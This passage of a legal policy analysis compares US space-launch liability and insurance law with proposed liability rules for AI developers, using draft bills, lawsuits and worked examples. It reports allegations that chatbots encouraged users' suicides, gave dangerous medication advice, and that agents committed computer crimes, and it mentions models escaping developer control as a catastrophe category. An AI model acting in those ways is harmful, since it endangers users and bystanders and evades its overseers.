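Trout makes this constitutional objection too and doubts that the awards would improve safety. Small accidents that signal a larger danger may be hard to identify, and different juries would produce very different estimates of the same risk. Developers might find good lawyers a better investment than safety research. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on estimating the risk, and that a jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a system failed. This is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't help the jury choose between a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, which would mean a $2 billion award, and a 0.002 percent chance, which would mean $20 million.

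The clinical trial example also leaves out how often developers would face such a case. If a system with this level of risk led to a successful lawsuit only once in every 20 deployments, the developer would pay an average of $100 million per deployment, not $2 billion. To bring the average up to $2 billion, the court would have to award $40 billion, which could bankrupt most developers.

Weil accepts that the proposal fails if catastrophes come without warning. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, adds that liability has little influence on governments that use AI, and that courts may be unable to collect from foreign developers with few assets in the country. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil would address this by basing punitive damages heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented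 the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

Weil also considers the nuclear model and rejects it for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the law can limit the owner's liability and rely on safety rules. But nobody yet knows how to do the same for an arbitrarily capable AI system, and Weil wants developers to have a strong financial reason to find out. The argument applies equally to copying launch law. It holds even if courts don't adopt punitive damages, because ordinary liability for a $10 billion accident already gives a rich developer a reason to look for better precautions.

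### The safety review for rockets

Launch companies answer to the FAA as well as to victims and insurers. The FAA reviews public safety before it grants a licence, and it can place observers at launch sites and factories. It can suspend a licence if the company breaks the rules, or stop a launch at once to protect public safety. A suspension normally takes effect immediately, even if the company appeals.

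Section 450.101 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets numerical limits on the risk from each launch, including a limit on expected casualties, the average number of casualties per launch.

| Who or what is at risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, excluding people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring launch operations | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties |
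| Workers at neighbouring launch operations as a group | 2 in 10,000 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a casualty |
| Any one worker at a neighbouring launch operation | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| An aircraft | 1 in 1 million chance of a hit by dangerous debris |
| Property critical to national interests | 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its function, or less if national security requires |

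A one-in-a-million chance of an accident with 100 casualties would use up the whole allowance for expected public casualties. Because an average can hide a small chance of a severe accident, the regulation has a separate rule for such accidents. The company can comply by using a system that ends the flight if the rocket strays, by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties, or by showing that the rocket is reliable enough to satisfy the FAA.

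These rules apply no matter who pays for an accident. If a rocket needs a $4 million safety system to meet the limits, the company must install it to get the licence, even if the government would pay for almost all the damage. The FAA can also demand changes after a failure. After the first Starship test flight ended in an explosion in April 2023, the FAA's investigation listed 63 corrective actions, and Starship did not fly again until November.

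Shavell points out that regulation works only as well as the rules officials can devise, and that a company that follows them still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. The launch limits apply to each flight, so total risk grows with the number of flights. If each of the 113 licensed launches and reentries in fiscal year 2023 had carried the maximum collective risk allowed for the public, flights at that rate would cause about one casualty every 88 years. The limits also barely cover ordinary property, so companies' incentive to protect an empty warehouse still comes mainly from liability and insurance.

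### What AI developers face instead

In early December 2026, no AI developer needed a federal licence to train or release a model. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), though Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. President Trump had announced a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which relies mostly on companies policing themselves, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

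Some developers had voluntarily gone further. Anthropic had given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It had also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September. These precautions may be valuable, but a company can abandon them when a competitor catches up, whereas a launch company cannot waive the FAA's limits.

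Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would come closer to the launch system. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms as of September. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

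The commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would resemble a launch company's duty to show the FAA that its rocket is safe. But the FAA checks the evidence against numerical limits, and nobody has comparable limits for an AI model, so officials would have to decide what counted as reasonable.

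In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model that posed a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. According to TechSpot, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models, and developers could pay them. An evaluator that found such a danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. To block the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

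The $1 billion threshold determines when officials may ask a judge to stop a model, and does not cap what its developer owes after an accident. If a model caused $3 billion of damage, the threshold would not reduce the victims' claims to $1 billion. If officials expected a model to cause at most $200 million of damage and no serious injuries, they could not block it under this provision, but its developer could still owe the full $200 million if that damage occurred.

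The draft would also put the burden of proof on the government. A launch company has to satisfy the FAA before it flies, but the Commerce Department would have to prove to a judge that a model was dangerous. The danger would have to be imminent, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A rocket with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 51 people would exceed the FAA's collective limit more than 500 times over, but a judge could reasonably decide that a model with the same chance of killing as many people posed no imminent danger.

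Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that AI safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company said it would revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and replies that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for.

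Amodei's outline of November 30 would give the government much more power. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. According to Parekh, developers would have to assess models from the start of training or internal use, and officials could stop a training run as well as a release. An agency could also block models that reached set capability levels without safeguards to match. Parekh compares the combined powers to a licence to train, which would make this the closest of the three plans to launch law.

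According to Parekh, Amodei argues in the essay that regulation and product liability should work together, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Similarly, a launch licence does not excuse a company from paying victims.

Congress could also make a safety review a condition of indemnity. Launch law already does this in effect, because section 50915 applies only to licensed activities. Trout and colleagues suggest that a government that promised to cover AI catastrophes could demand security measures, transparency or payments in return. Congress would have the most bargaining power before it made that promise. If it left the safety review for a later bill, developers would already have the protection and less reason to accept the review.

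## Who can claim, and for which losses

Launch law provides insurance and government payments only for third parties who suffer death, injury or property damage. A passenger on the rocket has no covered claim, and neither does a café that loses a week's trade because the police have closed the road. The case for treating AI developers like launch companies depends on these rules covering the right people and losses for AI too. They would cover bystanders who suffer physical harm, but not purely financial losses or chatbot users, who with their families have brought many of the current lawsuits against OpenAI.

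### Who is a third party

Section 440.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines a third party as anyone not on a list of participants. The table shows how this definition and a related rule about employees apply to people and organisations that an exploding rocket might harm.

| Who suffers the harm | Covered third-party claim? |
|---|---|
| A resident near the launch site | Yes |
| The launch company or any of its contractors | No |
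| The satellite's owner or any of its contractors | No |
| An employee of any of these companies | No |
| A crew member, passenger or government astronaut | No |
| A federal agency involved in the launch, or its contractors | No |
| An employee of that agency or its contractors | Yes |

The excluded group is large. A contractor is anyone involved "at any level, directly or indirectly", including a company that supplied a single component. Customers include anyone who bought the launch, has rights in the satellite or put property on board.

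The rules can treat two people with the same injury differently. If an explosion burns an Air Force engineer and a launch company technician standing side by side, the engineer has a covered claim because government personnel count as third parties. The technician does not, and would normally have to rely on workers' compensation, employers' insurance for injuries at work.

### Spaceports that did not know their own status

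Even people in the launch industry have trouble telling who is a third party. In 2016 GAO asked spaceport operators, launch companies and insurers whether the operator of a launch site is a third party. Six said it was a participant, one said it was a third party, and six said it could be either or both, depending on the circumstances.

An accident in October 2014 had shown why this mattered. An Antares rocket exploded seconds after lift-off in Virginia and did about $15 million of damage to a launch pad owned by a state authority. The authority's insurance covered aircraft accidents but excluded rockets, according to *Perspectives on Commercial Spaceport Insurance for a Catastrophic Launch Failure* (Force, 2017). The launch company and the authority each paid $5 million towards repairs. NASA added $5 million it had intended for other projects, after members of Congress from Virginia pressed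 it.

FAA officials told GAO that the rules clearly treat a spaceport that hosts a launch as a contractor of the launch company. The company's liability policy therefore protects the spaceport if a neighbour sues, but need not cover damage to the spaceport's own launch pad. Force, who was the chief lawyer for a spaceport in New Mexico, reads the law the same way.

The FAA also accepted that a spaceport could in theory be both a participant and a third party in the same launch. When a SpaceX rocket exploded during a test at Cape Canaveral in September 2016, officials said that Space Florida, a state body that had invested in facilities nearby, would be a third party for any damage to its property. Space Florida also held the licence for another launch site at Cape Canaveral, and would be a participant in any launch it hosted there. One spaceport operator sent the FAA hypothetical cases and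 got only general guidance. GAO recommended that the FAA explain its interpretation better.

The participants in a launch are professionals with written contracts. An AI model, by contrast, may reach the public through a cloud company, an app maker and an employer, and the person it harms may not know which developer trained it.

### Reciprocal waivers

Participants also give up most of their claims against each other. Hundreds of companies can take part in a single launch, according to Perkins Coie's *Space Flight Liability* (2023), and without these waivers a failure could leave many of them suing one another.

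To see how the waivers would work, suppose a launch company's technician carelessly damages a fuel line. The rocket explodes, destroys a $150 million satellite and burns an engineer who works for the satellite's owner.

1. The launch company and the satellite owner sign an agreement and send it to the FAA at least 30 days before the licensed activity begins. If the government is taking part or has property at risk, the FAA signs for the United States.
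2. Each of them gives up claims against the others for damage to its own property and injuries to its own employees, "regardless of fault". The satellite owner therefore cannot sue for the $150 million, even though the technician was careless.
3. Each company accepts responsibility for its own employees. The engineer has signed nothing and may still sue the launch company, but the satellite owner must then reimburse the launch company.
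4. Both companies pass these duties down by contract. The launch company must get the same waiver from its contractors and subcontractors. The satellite owner must get it from its own contractors and customers, such as a university with an instrument on board.

The government gives up less than the companies do. It waives only claims above the required insurance, so it can still collect up to $100 million for damage to its own property.

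The waivers do not apply to harm from wilful misconduct. If the launch company's managers had known the fuel line was broken and launched anyway, the satellite owner could probably sue. Perkins Coie suggest that gross negligence might also defeat a waiver, but the regulation mentions only wilful misconduct.

A satellite owner can accept these terms because it can insure against its own losses. Force describes policies that pay for a lost satellite, a replacement launch or the revenue the satellite would have earned. In 2016, owners had insurance on more than 250 of the 430 commercial satellites in orbit.

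Passengers and crew sign waivers too. They give up claims against the government, and the regulation also requires passengers and the launch company to give up claims against each other. The requirement for waivers between passengers and the company was due to lapse in September 2025 unless Congress extended it. Some states have gone further with laws that shield spaceflight companies from passengers' lawsuits. Tse (2013), in *One Giant Leap [Backwards] for Mankind*, argued that these laws hurt the industry as well as victims, because cautious customers will avoid a flight if they cannot recover damages for an accident.

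### Which losses count

The launch regulation defines bodily injury broadly, as physical injury, sickness, disease, disability, shock, mental anguish, mental injury or death. It limits property damage to tangible property, such as a house or a car. Neither definition includes lost sales, deleted files, leaked medical records or a ruined reputation.

If debris destroys a factory, its owner has a property claim, but a supplier that loses orders while the factory is closed does not. This gap is tolerable for rockets because falling debris does most of its harm by hitting people and things.

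AI causes a wider range of losses. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints that states and private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Most of their examples involve physical harm or advice that could lead to it, such as encouragement of suicide or dangerous medical advice. But the states also complain about poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data and agents that commit computer crimes.

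The launch definitions would cover the deaths and injuries in these complaints, but not the bad tax advice or the data collection. They also fit state lawsuits poorly, because a state that sues over misleading safety claims has usually suffered no injury or property damage itself.

The regulation's definition of bodily injury includes mental anguish. If a company leaked someone's conversations with a therapy chatbot, that person could therefore argue that the resulting distress was a bodily injury. The loss of privacy and the money spent dealing with the leak would not count.

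### When a chatbot's user is the victim

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot validated and encouraged his plans, according to their lawyers' statement, Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the legal claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence.

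OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The Raines sued in San Francisco Superior Court, which coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three more to join them, including one on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who also died by suicide. Late in 2026 it was still unclear whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Another case, over two deaths, is in federal court, where a judge refused in April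 to dismiss or pause it (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

Adam Raine would probably not be a third party under the launch definition, although his death would be a kind of loss that launch law covers. The definition excludes launch customers and passengers. Raine was like a customer because he used the service himself, and like a passenger because the alleged harm came from using it.

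The launch regulation requires a passenger to promise to reimburse the government for claims "brought by anyone" over the passenger's injuries, including claims by the passenger's family. If Congress gave AI developers the same protection, a dead user's parents might have a claim of their own, but the user's estate might have to repay whatever they won in court.

### Deployers' customers and bystanders

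People who use AI through another business are harder to classify. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it wrongly said that he could apply after the trip. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible (Haykel, 2025, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*). If the airline had used an outside developer's model, the airline would be the developer's customer, but Moffatt's position would be unclear, because he would have used the model without buying anything from the developer. Launch law would not cover him in any case, since he lost only money.

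Whether a user counts as a third party matters more when the harm is physical. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege Google's Gemini coached their 13-year-old daughter in planning her suicide, on a laptop issued by her school. The girl did not buy the service, so she would be a third party if only buyers counted as participants. But launch law excludes passengers even if someone else paid for the seat, and by that standard she would be a participant. Congress would have to choose between these readings to determine whether the insurance had to cover her.

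Bystanders fit launch law's definition of a third party much better. Fortune (2025) reported that the estate of a woman killed by a ChatGPT user was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, in the first lawsuit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The woman would be a third party, and her death is a covered loss. Someone hurt in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University would also be a third party. OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a woman's lawsuit over that attack, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Being a third party would not help her overcome that argument, because launch law covers only claims that succeed under ordinary tort law.

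### What AI contracts already do

AI developers already use contracts to limit their losses. When a developer sells access to a business, its standard terms commonly exclude lost profits and limit its liability to about what the customer paid over the previous year. The business often promises to cover claims that arise from its own product. In return, many developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. Large customers can negotiate better terms.

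Suppose a retailer pays a developer $200,000 a year and an error by the model costs the retailer $5 million. If the developer's liability is limited to one year's fees, the retailer could recover at most $200,000 and would have to bear the other $4.8 million or claim on its own insurance. The launch waiver is even stricter, because a launch customer would recover nothing from the launch company after an ordinary accident.

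Reciprocal waivers might suit some of these business relationships. A developer and a large bank can both hire lawyers, buy insurance and price the risk. The bank would give up its right to sue the only company able to fix the model, which would weaken the developer's incentive to fix it, but the bank can ask for a discount in return.

A consumer using a chatbot, by contrast, cannot negotiate the terms, usually has no insurance for the harm and gains little from a developer's promise not to sue. The first private spaceflight passengers at least expected a dangerous trip. Tse found advertised ticket prices of $95,000 to $250,000 and cites an estimate that about 4 percent of the people who had flown in space had died. Someone who asks a chatbot for homework help has no comparable warning.

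Consumer contracts nevertheless contain similar limits. OpenAI cited limited liability and misuse of the chatbot in its defence against the Raines, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. American courts generally do not let a seller's disclaimer defeat a claim for physical injury from a defective product, and children can usually cancel their contracts. The result may depend on whether a chatbot is legally a product. Haykel writes that American courts have typically treated software on its own as a service, though this may be changing. If Congress imposed launch-style waivers on consumers, it would remove by statute rights that courts often refuse to let companies remove by contract.

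### Three accidents

The table applies the launch definitions to a car crash, a chatbot's medical advice and a payment failure.

| Accident | Is the victim a third party? | Is the loss covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car hits a pedestrian | Yes | Yes |
| A chatbot's advice harms its user | Probably not | Yes, if the harm is physical or mental |
| An AI agent disables a payment network and shops lose sales | Yes, if they did not use the agent | No |

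If the pedestrian won a $3 million claim for her injuries, the required insurance would pay it. Juries have begun to hold carmakers liable for such crashes. In August 2025 one found Tesla partly liable for a death in a crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Haykel describes the verdict as the first of its kind in the United States. But if the car also injured a rider in its back seat, launch law would treat the rider as a passenger with no covered claim, even if the same software fault had caused the rider and the pedestrian the same injury.

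Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. If Congress copied the launch law's definition of a third party but not its waivers, the family of a chatbot user like her could still sue, but the law would not guarantee any insurance to pay them. The government would not pay the family's claim either, so the developer would be no better off. If Congress copied the waivers too, the developer would escape the lawsuit unless it had committed wilful misconduct.

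Now suppose that the payment network fails for a day and 100,000 shops each lose $3,000 in profit:

100,000 × $3,000 = $300 million

Neither the required insurance nor the government would pay any of it. A fishmonger might argue that fish that spoiled because customers could not pay counts as damaged property, but most shops would have only financial losses. If the agent had physically ruined the network's servers, the network's owner would have suffered property damage. But if the owner had itself deployed the agent, it would be a customer and have no covered claim. Ordinary tort law would not help the shops much more, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses by people whose own property is undamaged.

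A supporter of the launch model could reply that Congress need not copy the definitions word for word. It could count users as third parties and add financial losses to the list. That would help many more victims, but it would also change what the government was promising to pay for. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and one in every million suffers an injury that leads to a successful claim for $3 million in a given year:

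500 × $3 million = $1.5 billion

That is the size of the government's launch tier before inflation, and these claims would reach it without a catastrophe. If the AI version added up users' claims over a year, taxpayers could pay for routine injuries caused by a product. Congress could avoid this by requiring developers to insure against harm to users and excluding that harm from government coverage.

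## Harm with many causes and no single event

Launch law sets the required insurance and the limit on government payment separately for each launch, so it works only when each claim can be tied to a particular launch. It is usually easy to trace debris to a failed rocket, and just as easy to trace a pedestrian's injury to a crash by a driverless car. But the premise that harm comes from one identifiable event fails when a fault in one AI model causes thousands of separate accidents, when several companies and a criminal all contribute to a single attack, or when harm is visible only in statistics.

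### One limit for each launch

Section 50914 of the U.S. Code caps required insurance at $500 million for "the total claims related to one launch or reentry". Section 50915 uses almost the same words for the government's tier, and it limits a compensation plan to $1.5 billion "for a single event or incident". The maximum probable loss (MPL) is also estimated for one launch. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the insurance policy's limit must likewise apply to the total claims from any particular launch.

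The drafters took this link for granted. The 1988 law required insurance "in connection with any particular launch", but Congress dropped those words as surplus when it reorganised the statute in 1994.

A company that launches 100 times a year therefore has 100 separate limits, so an accident in March doesn't use up the coverage for a launch in April. All the harm from one launch counts together, however far apart the victims are. If a rocket breaks windows in Texas at liftoff and drops debris on a Caribbean island minutes later, both groups of victims share one insurance limit and one government limit.

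### Debris from Starship

On January 16, 2025, SpaceX's seventh Starship test flight ended in an explosion over the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory in the Caribbean. Zimmermann's *The Sky is Falling!* describes debris on roads, in driveways and on a tennis court. Within a week, people had reported debris on every beach on Providenciales, one of the main islands. Officials told residents that the debris still belonged to the spacecraft's owner, so nobody had to work out whose it was.

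The FAA said it had no reports of injuries, according to Fortune (2025), although pilots of several aircraft asked to divert because they were running low on fuel while waiting for the debris to clear. The FAA later verified "minor damage to a vehicle located in South Caicos", according to CNN's *The most powerful rocket ever built exploded over a populated island*.

The car's owner would have had a simple case, because the time, place, rocket and loss were known. Britain could also have claimed compensation from the United States under the Liability Convention without proving that anyone was careless. Press coverage of the damaged car does not mention a claim or a payment.

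The next flight exploded seven weeks later, and SpaceX sent teams to collect debris in the Bahamas, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Bahamian Government says debris from rocket fell in its airspace* (2025). Before the ninth flight, the British government asked the United States to consider moving the launch site or changing the rocket's path. ProPublica reported that the FAA instead approved the flight with a larger danger zone for aircraft, which could affect 175 flights and would close the main airport in the Turks and Caicos during the launch window. An airline could trace its losses from such a closure to one launch, but launch law would not cover them because they are purely financial.

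Mexican President Claudia Sheinbaum also complained, saying in June 2025 that Mexico would take legal action over debris in the border state of Tamaulipas, according to Courthouse News' *Mexico to pursue legal action over falling SpaceX rocket debris* (2025). She later said officials had nearly finished studying the damage and were still reviewing the legal questions, according to Mexico Business News' *Mexico Sanctions SpaceX for Unauthorized Activities*. Neither article describes a formal claim.

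The one-launch rule is harder to apply to a lawsuit in Texas. Homeowners near the Starship launch site sued SpaceX in federal court on April 30, 2026. *SpaceX Sued Over Rocket Noise Damage To Homes* (Martínez, 2026) identifies the case as *Aguilar v. Space Exploration Technologies Corporation*. Runnels (2026) reports that the 80 plaintiffs own 53 homes and blame the damage on sonic booms from 11 tests between April 2023 and October 2025. They accuse the company of negligence, gross negligence and trespass, which are ordinary tort claims. The launch statute only requires a federal court to hear them.

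The earliest of the 11 tests was Starship's first flight, which destroyed its launch pad and threw debris three quarters of a mile. Albeck-Ripka reported at the time that brown grime fell for miles and that at least one window shattered in Port Isabel, about six miles away.

A foundation that cracks over two and a half years may have no single date of damage, unlike a shattered window. One plaintiff needs $100,000 of foundation repairs, according to *80 Texas residents are suing SpaceX* (Popa, 2026). If several test launches each widened the crack, each caused part of that cost, and each has its own insurance and its own limit. The same difficulty arises in California, where people with damage from launches at Vandenberg Space Force Base send their claims to SpaceX's insurance address. They must give the exact date of the damage, or a range of dates if they don't know it, according to the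 base's *Launch Related Damage Claims*.

So far the problem has had little practical effect because the sums are small. If all 53 homes in the Texas case needed repairs of the same size, the total would be:

53 × $100,000 = $5.3 million

This is about 1 percent of the $500 million in insurance that the FAA required for a single Starship flight. Dividing the damage among launches would affect who pays only if the claims came close to a limit. As of 2014, GAO knew of no third-party claim that had exceeded a launch company's insurance, and nothing in the reports about Starship suggests that claims from its flights will.

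The Texas case has moved slowly. In July 2026 SpaceX asked the judge to cut back the claims (Brewer 2026, *SpaceX Looks To Trim Damages From Suit Over Rocket Noise*). The homeowners have opposed the company's request to pause discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other, and complained that SpaceX's "answer to everything is delay" (Law360, *Texas Homeowners Say SpaceX Stalling In Rocket Noise Suit*).

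### One fault and 10,000 fires

Suppose thousands of buildings use the same AI model to control their heating. A faulty update makes boilers overheat and starts 10,000 fires, each of which does $200,000 of damage to a neighbour's property, for a total of $2 billion. The neighbours are third parties with property damage, so launch law's definitions would cover them.

The table assumes that all claims against the developer succeed, the required insurance is $100 million per event, and the government's tier is $4.0 billion per event.

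| How the law counts the fires | Insurer pays | Government pays, if Congress provides the money | Developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event, because one update caused them all | $100 million | $1.9 billion | nothing |
| Four events of $500 million, one for each version of the model with the fault | $400 million | $1.6 billion | nothing |
| 10,000 events | $2 billion | nothing | nothing |
| 10,000 events, but the policy pays at most $300 million a year | $300 million | nothing | $1.7 billion |

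The damage is the same in every row. The insurer would argue that it came from one event, and the Treasury would argue that it came from 10,000. The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because few insurers would agree to pay up to $100 million for each of an unlimited number of accidents. It is also the worst result for the developer, which owes $1.7 billion even though the government's tier never applies, because no single fire costs more than $100 million.

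How events are counted can also increase what taxpayers owe. If each fire did $1 million of damage, the total would be $10 billion. If the fires counted as one event, the government would pay $4.0 billion and the developer would owe $5.9 billion. If they counted as four equal events, the government would pay $9.6 billion and the developer would owe nothing. A per-event limit on government spending therefore doesn't limit total spending unless the law also defines an event.

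After terrorists flew two planes into the World Trade Center in 2001, its leaseholder argued that there had been two occurrences, and its insurers argued that there had been one. The property insurance covered about $3.5 billion per occurrence, so billions of dollars depended on the answer. In 2004, one federal jury found that several insurers were bound by policy wording that made the attack a single occurrence, and another jury found two occurrences under the wording that applied to nine other insurers.

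Congress could avoid that dispute by defining "occurrence". Some product insurers use a batch clause, which treats all the injuries from one defect as a single occurrence. A similar definition would work for the boilers if investigators could show that the same update had caused every fire.

A per-event liability cap would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to a launch. After a launch failure, investigators study one vehicle and the data it sent back. A chatbot can give a dangerous answer in one conversation and a safe answer to nearly the same question in another, and its developer may have changed the model in between. The parties could spend years arguing about whether 10,000 bad answers came from one fault or from hundreds.

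A yearly limit would remove the need to count events. Nuclear insurers go further and set a single limit for the lifetime of a site. But if the tier of government coverage also applied to yearly losses, taxpayers could end up paying for routine accidents.

### An attack with many contributors

Launch accidents also have many contributors, and launch law deals with them well. The required insurance policy must cover the launch company, its customers, their contractors and the government, so the same policy pays the victim no matter which of them a court holds responsible. The victim still has to win a claim, but doesn't depend on a small supplier having its own insurance.

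AI companies could usefully copy this. Tran describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model, which anyone can download. If the chatbot gives false health information, the firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the law has not settled whether the American company is also liable. A single insurance policy protecting both companies would pay whether or not the American company was liable.

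But companies can arrange a shared policy only if they know about each other, and people who misuse AI models do not usually identify themselves to the developer. A criminal planning a cyberattack might download a cheap open model, or buy access to another model from an unauthorized reseller. In either case, the developer may never learn who the attacker is.

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a hospital's systems and patients die. The attacker used an open model that someone else had fine-tuned (trained further) so it would no longer refuse criminal requests. The hospital had also failed to install a security update. The families win $100 million, and the court divides the responsibility.

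| Contributor | Share of responsibility | Amount | Can the families collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 60 percent | $60 million | No, nobody can find the attacker |
| Hospital | 25 percent | $25 million | Yes |
| Fine-tuner | 10 percent | $10 million | No, the fine-tuner has no money |
| Developer | 5 percent | $5 million | Yes |

If each contributor owes only its own share, the families collect $30 million, including $5 million from the developer. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the whole $100 million from the developer, which could then try to recover $25 million from the hospital. American states use different versions of these two rules. An official's estimate of the developer's largest plausible loss from the same attack would therefore differ by a factor of 20 depending on the rule, before considering how likely the attack was.

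The families would also have to show that the model made a difference. A developer's lawyers could argue that the attacker used old methods, which AI had only made faster and cheaper, and that good security would have stopped the attack. The first argument is weaker than it may seem, because if AI lets a gang attack eight hospitals instead of five, it causes three extra attacks even if the methods are old. But no hospital can prove it was one of the three.

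Courts may also refuse to hold a company responsible for someone else's deliberate crime, especially if the company could not have foreseen it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), however, argues that AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their systems. It compares them to nuclear operators, which it says remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operators' security was inadequate.

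The nuclear comparison works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers. The developer can then look for signs that someone is reselling access and close the accounts, much as a nuclear plant's owner can control who enters. A developer that has released an open model cannot take back the copies, so a court could judge only the precautions it took before release.

Kierans and colleagues also cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats did not carry one. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse poor account checks just by showing that its competitors' checks were equally poor.

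If an AI law copied section 50915, payment to the hospital's victims could depend on which defendant they won against. The exclusion for wilful misconduct covers only the licence holder's own misconduct, so a stranger's crime would not stop the government from paying a successful claim against the developer. But the section covers only claims against the licence holder, its customers and contractors, their contractors, and passengers. A fine-tuner who downloaded the model and never dealt with the developer is probably none of these. If the families won only against the fine-tuner, neither the developer's insurance nor the government would pay them.

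### Harm that shows only in statistics

Sometimes AI harms a group of people, but none of them can show that it harmed them individually. Suppose that 50,000 equally qualified people from a minority group apply for jobs through an AI screening tool. A fair tool would select 5,000 of them for interviews, but this one selects only 4,000. The bias costs 1,000 people an interview, and 46,000 people receive a rejection. The chance that bias caused any particular rejection is

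1,000 ÷ 46,000 ≈ 2.2 percent

In an ordinary civil case, the victim must show a greater than 50 percent chance that the defendant caused the loss. None of the 46,000 could show that from these figures. They might have a remedy under employment law, which allows applicants to use statistics to challenge a biased hiring practice. Launch law would not help, because a lost interview is neither an injury nor property damage.

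The same difficulty can affect claims over deaths, which launch law does cover. If r₀ is the rate of harm without AI and r₁ is the higher rate with it, and the cases are otherwise alike, the chance that AI caused any one case is

(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁

The probability that AI caused a particular harm is more than half only if AI more than doubles the rate of that harm. Suppose an AI system decides which emergency patients a group of hospitals treats first, and 100 of those patients would have died without it. In the table, each death is valued at $3 million, and the families are assumed to have only statistical evidence.

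| Deaths with AI | Deaths AI caused | Chance that AI caused a given death | Harm AI caused | Total the families win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 30 | 23 percent | $90 million | nothing |
| 230 | 130 | 57 percent | $390 million | $690 million |

The developer pays nothing if 130 patients die, even though it caused 30 of the deaths, but if 230 die, all the families win, including 100 whose relatives would have died anyway. A court could instead award each family a share of its loss equal to the chance that AI caused it. With 130 deaths, each family would receive about $692,000, for a total of $90 million, which equals the harm AI caused. Many states already allow something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. The court would need a reliable estimate of how many patients would have died without the system, which is hard to get once every hospital uses it.

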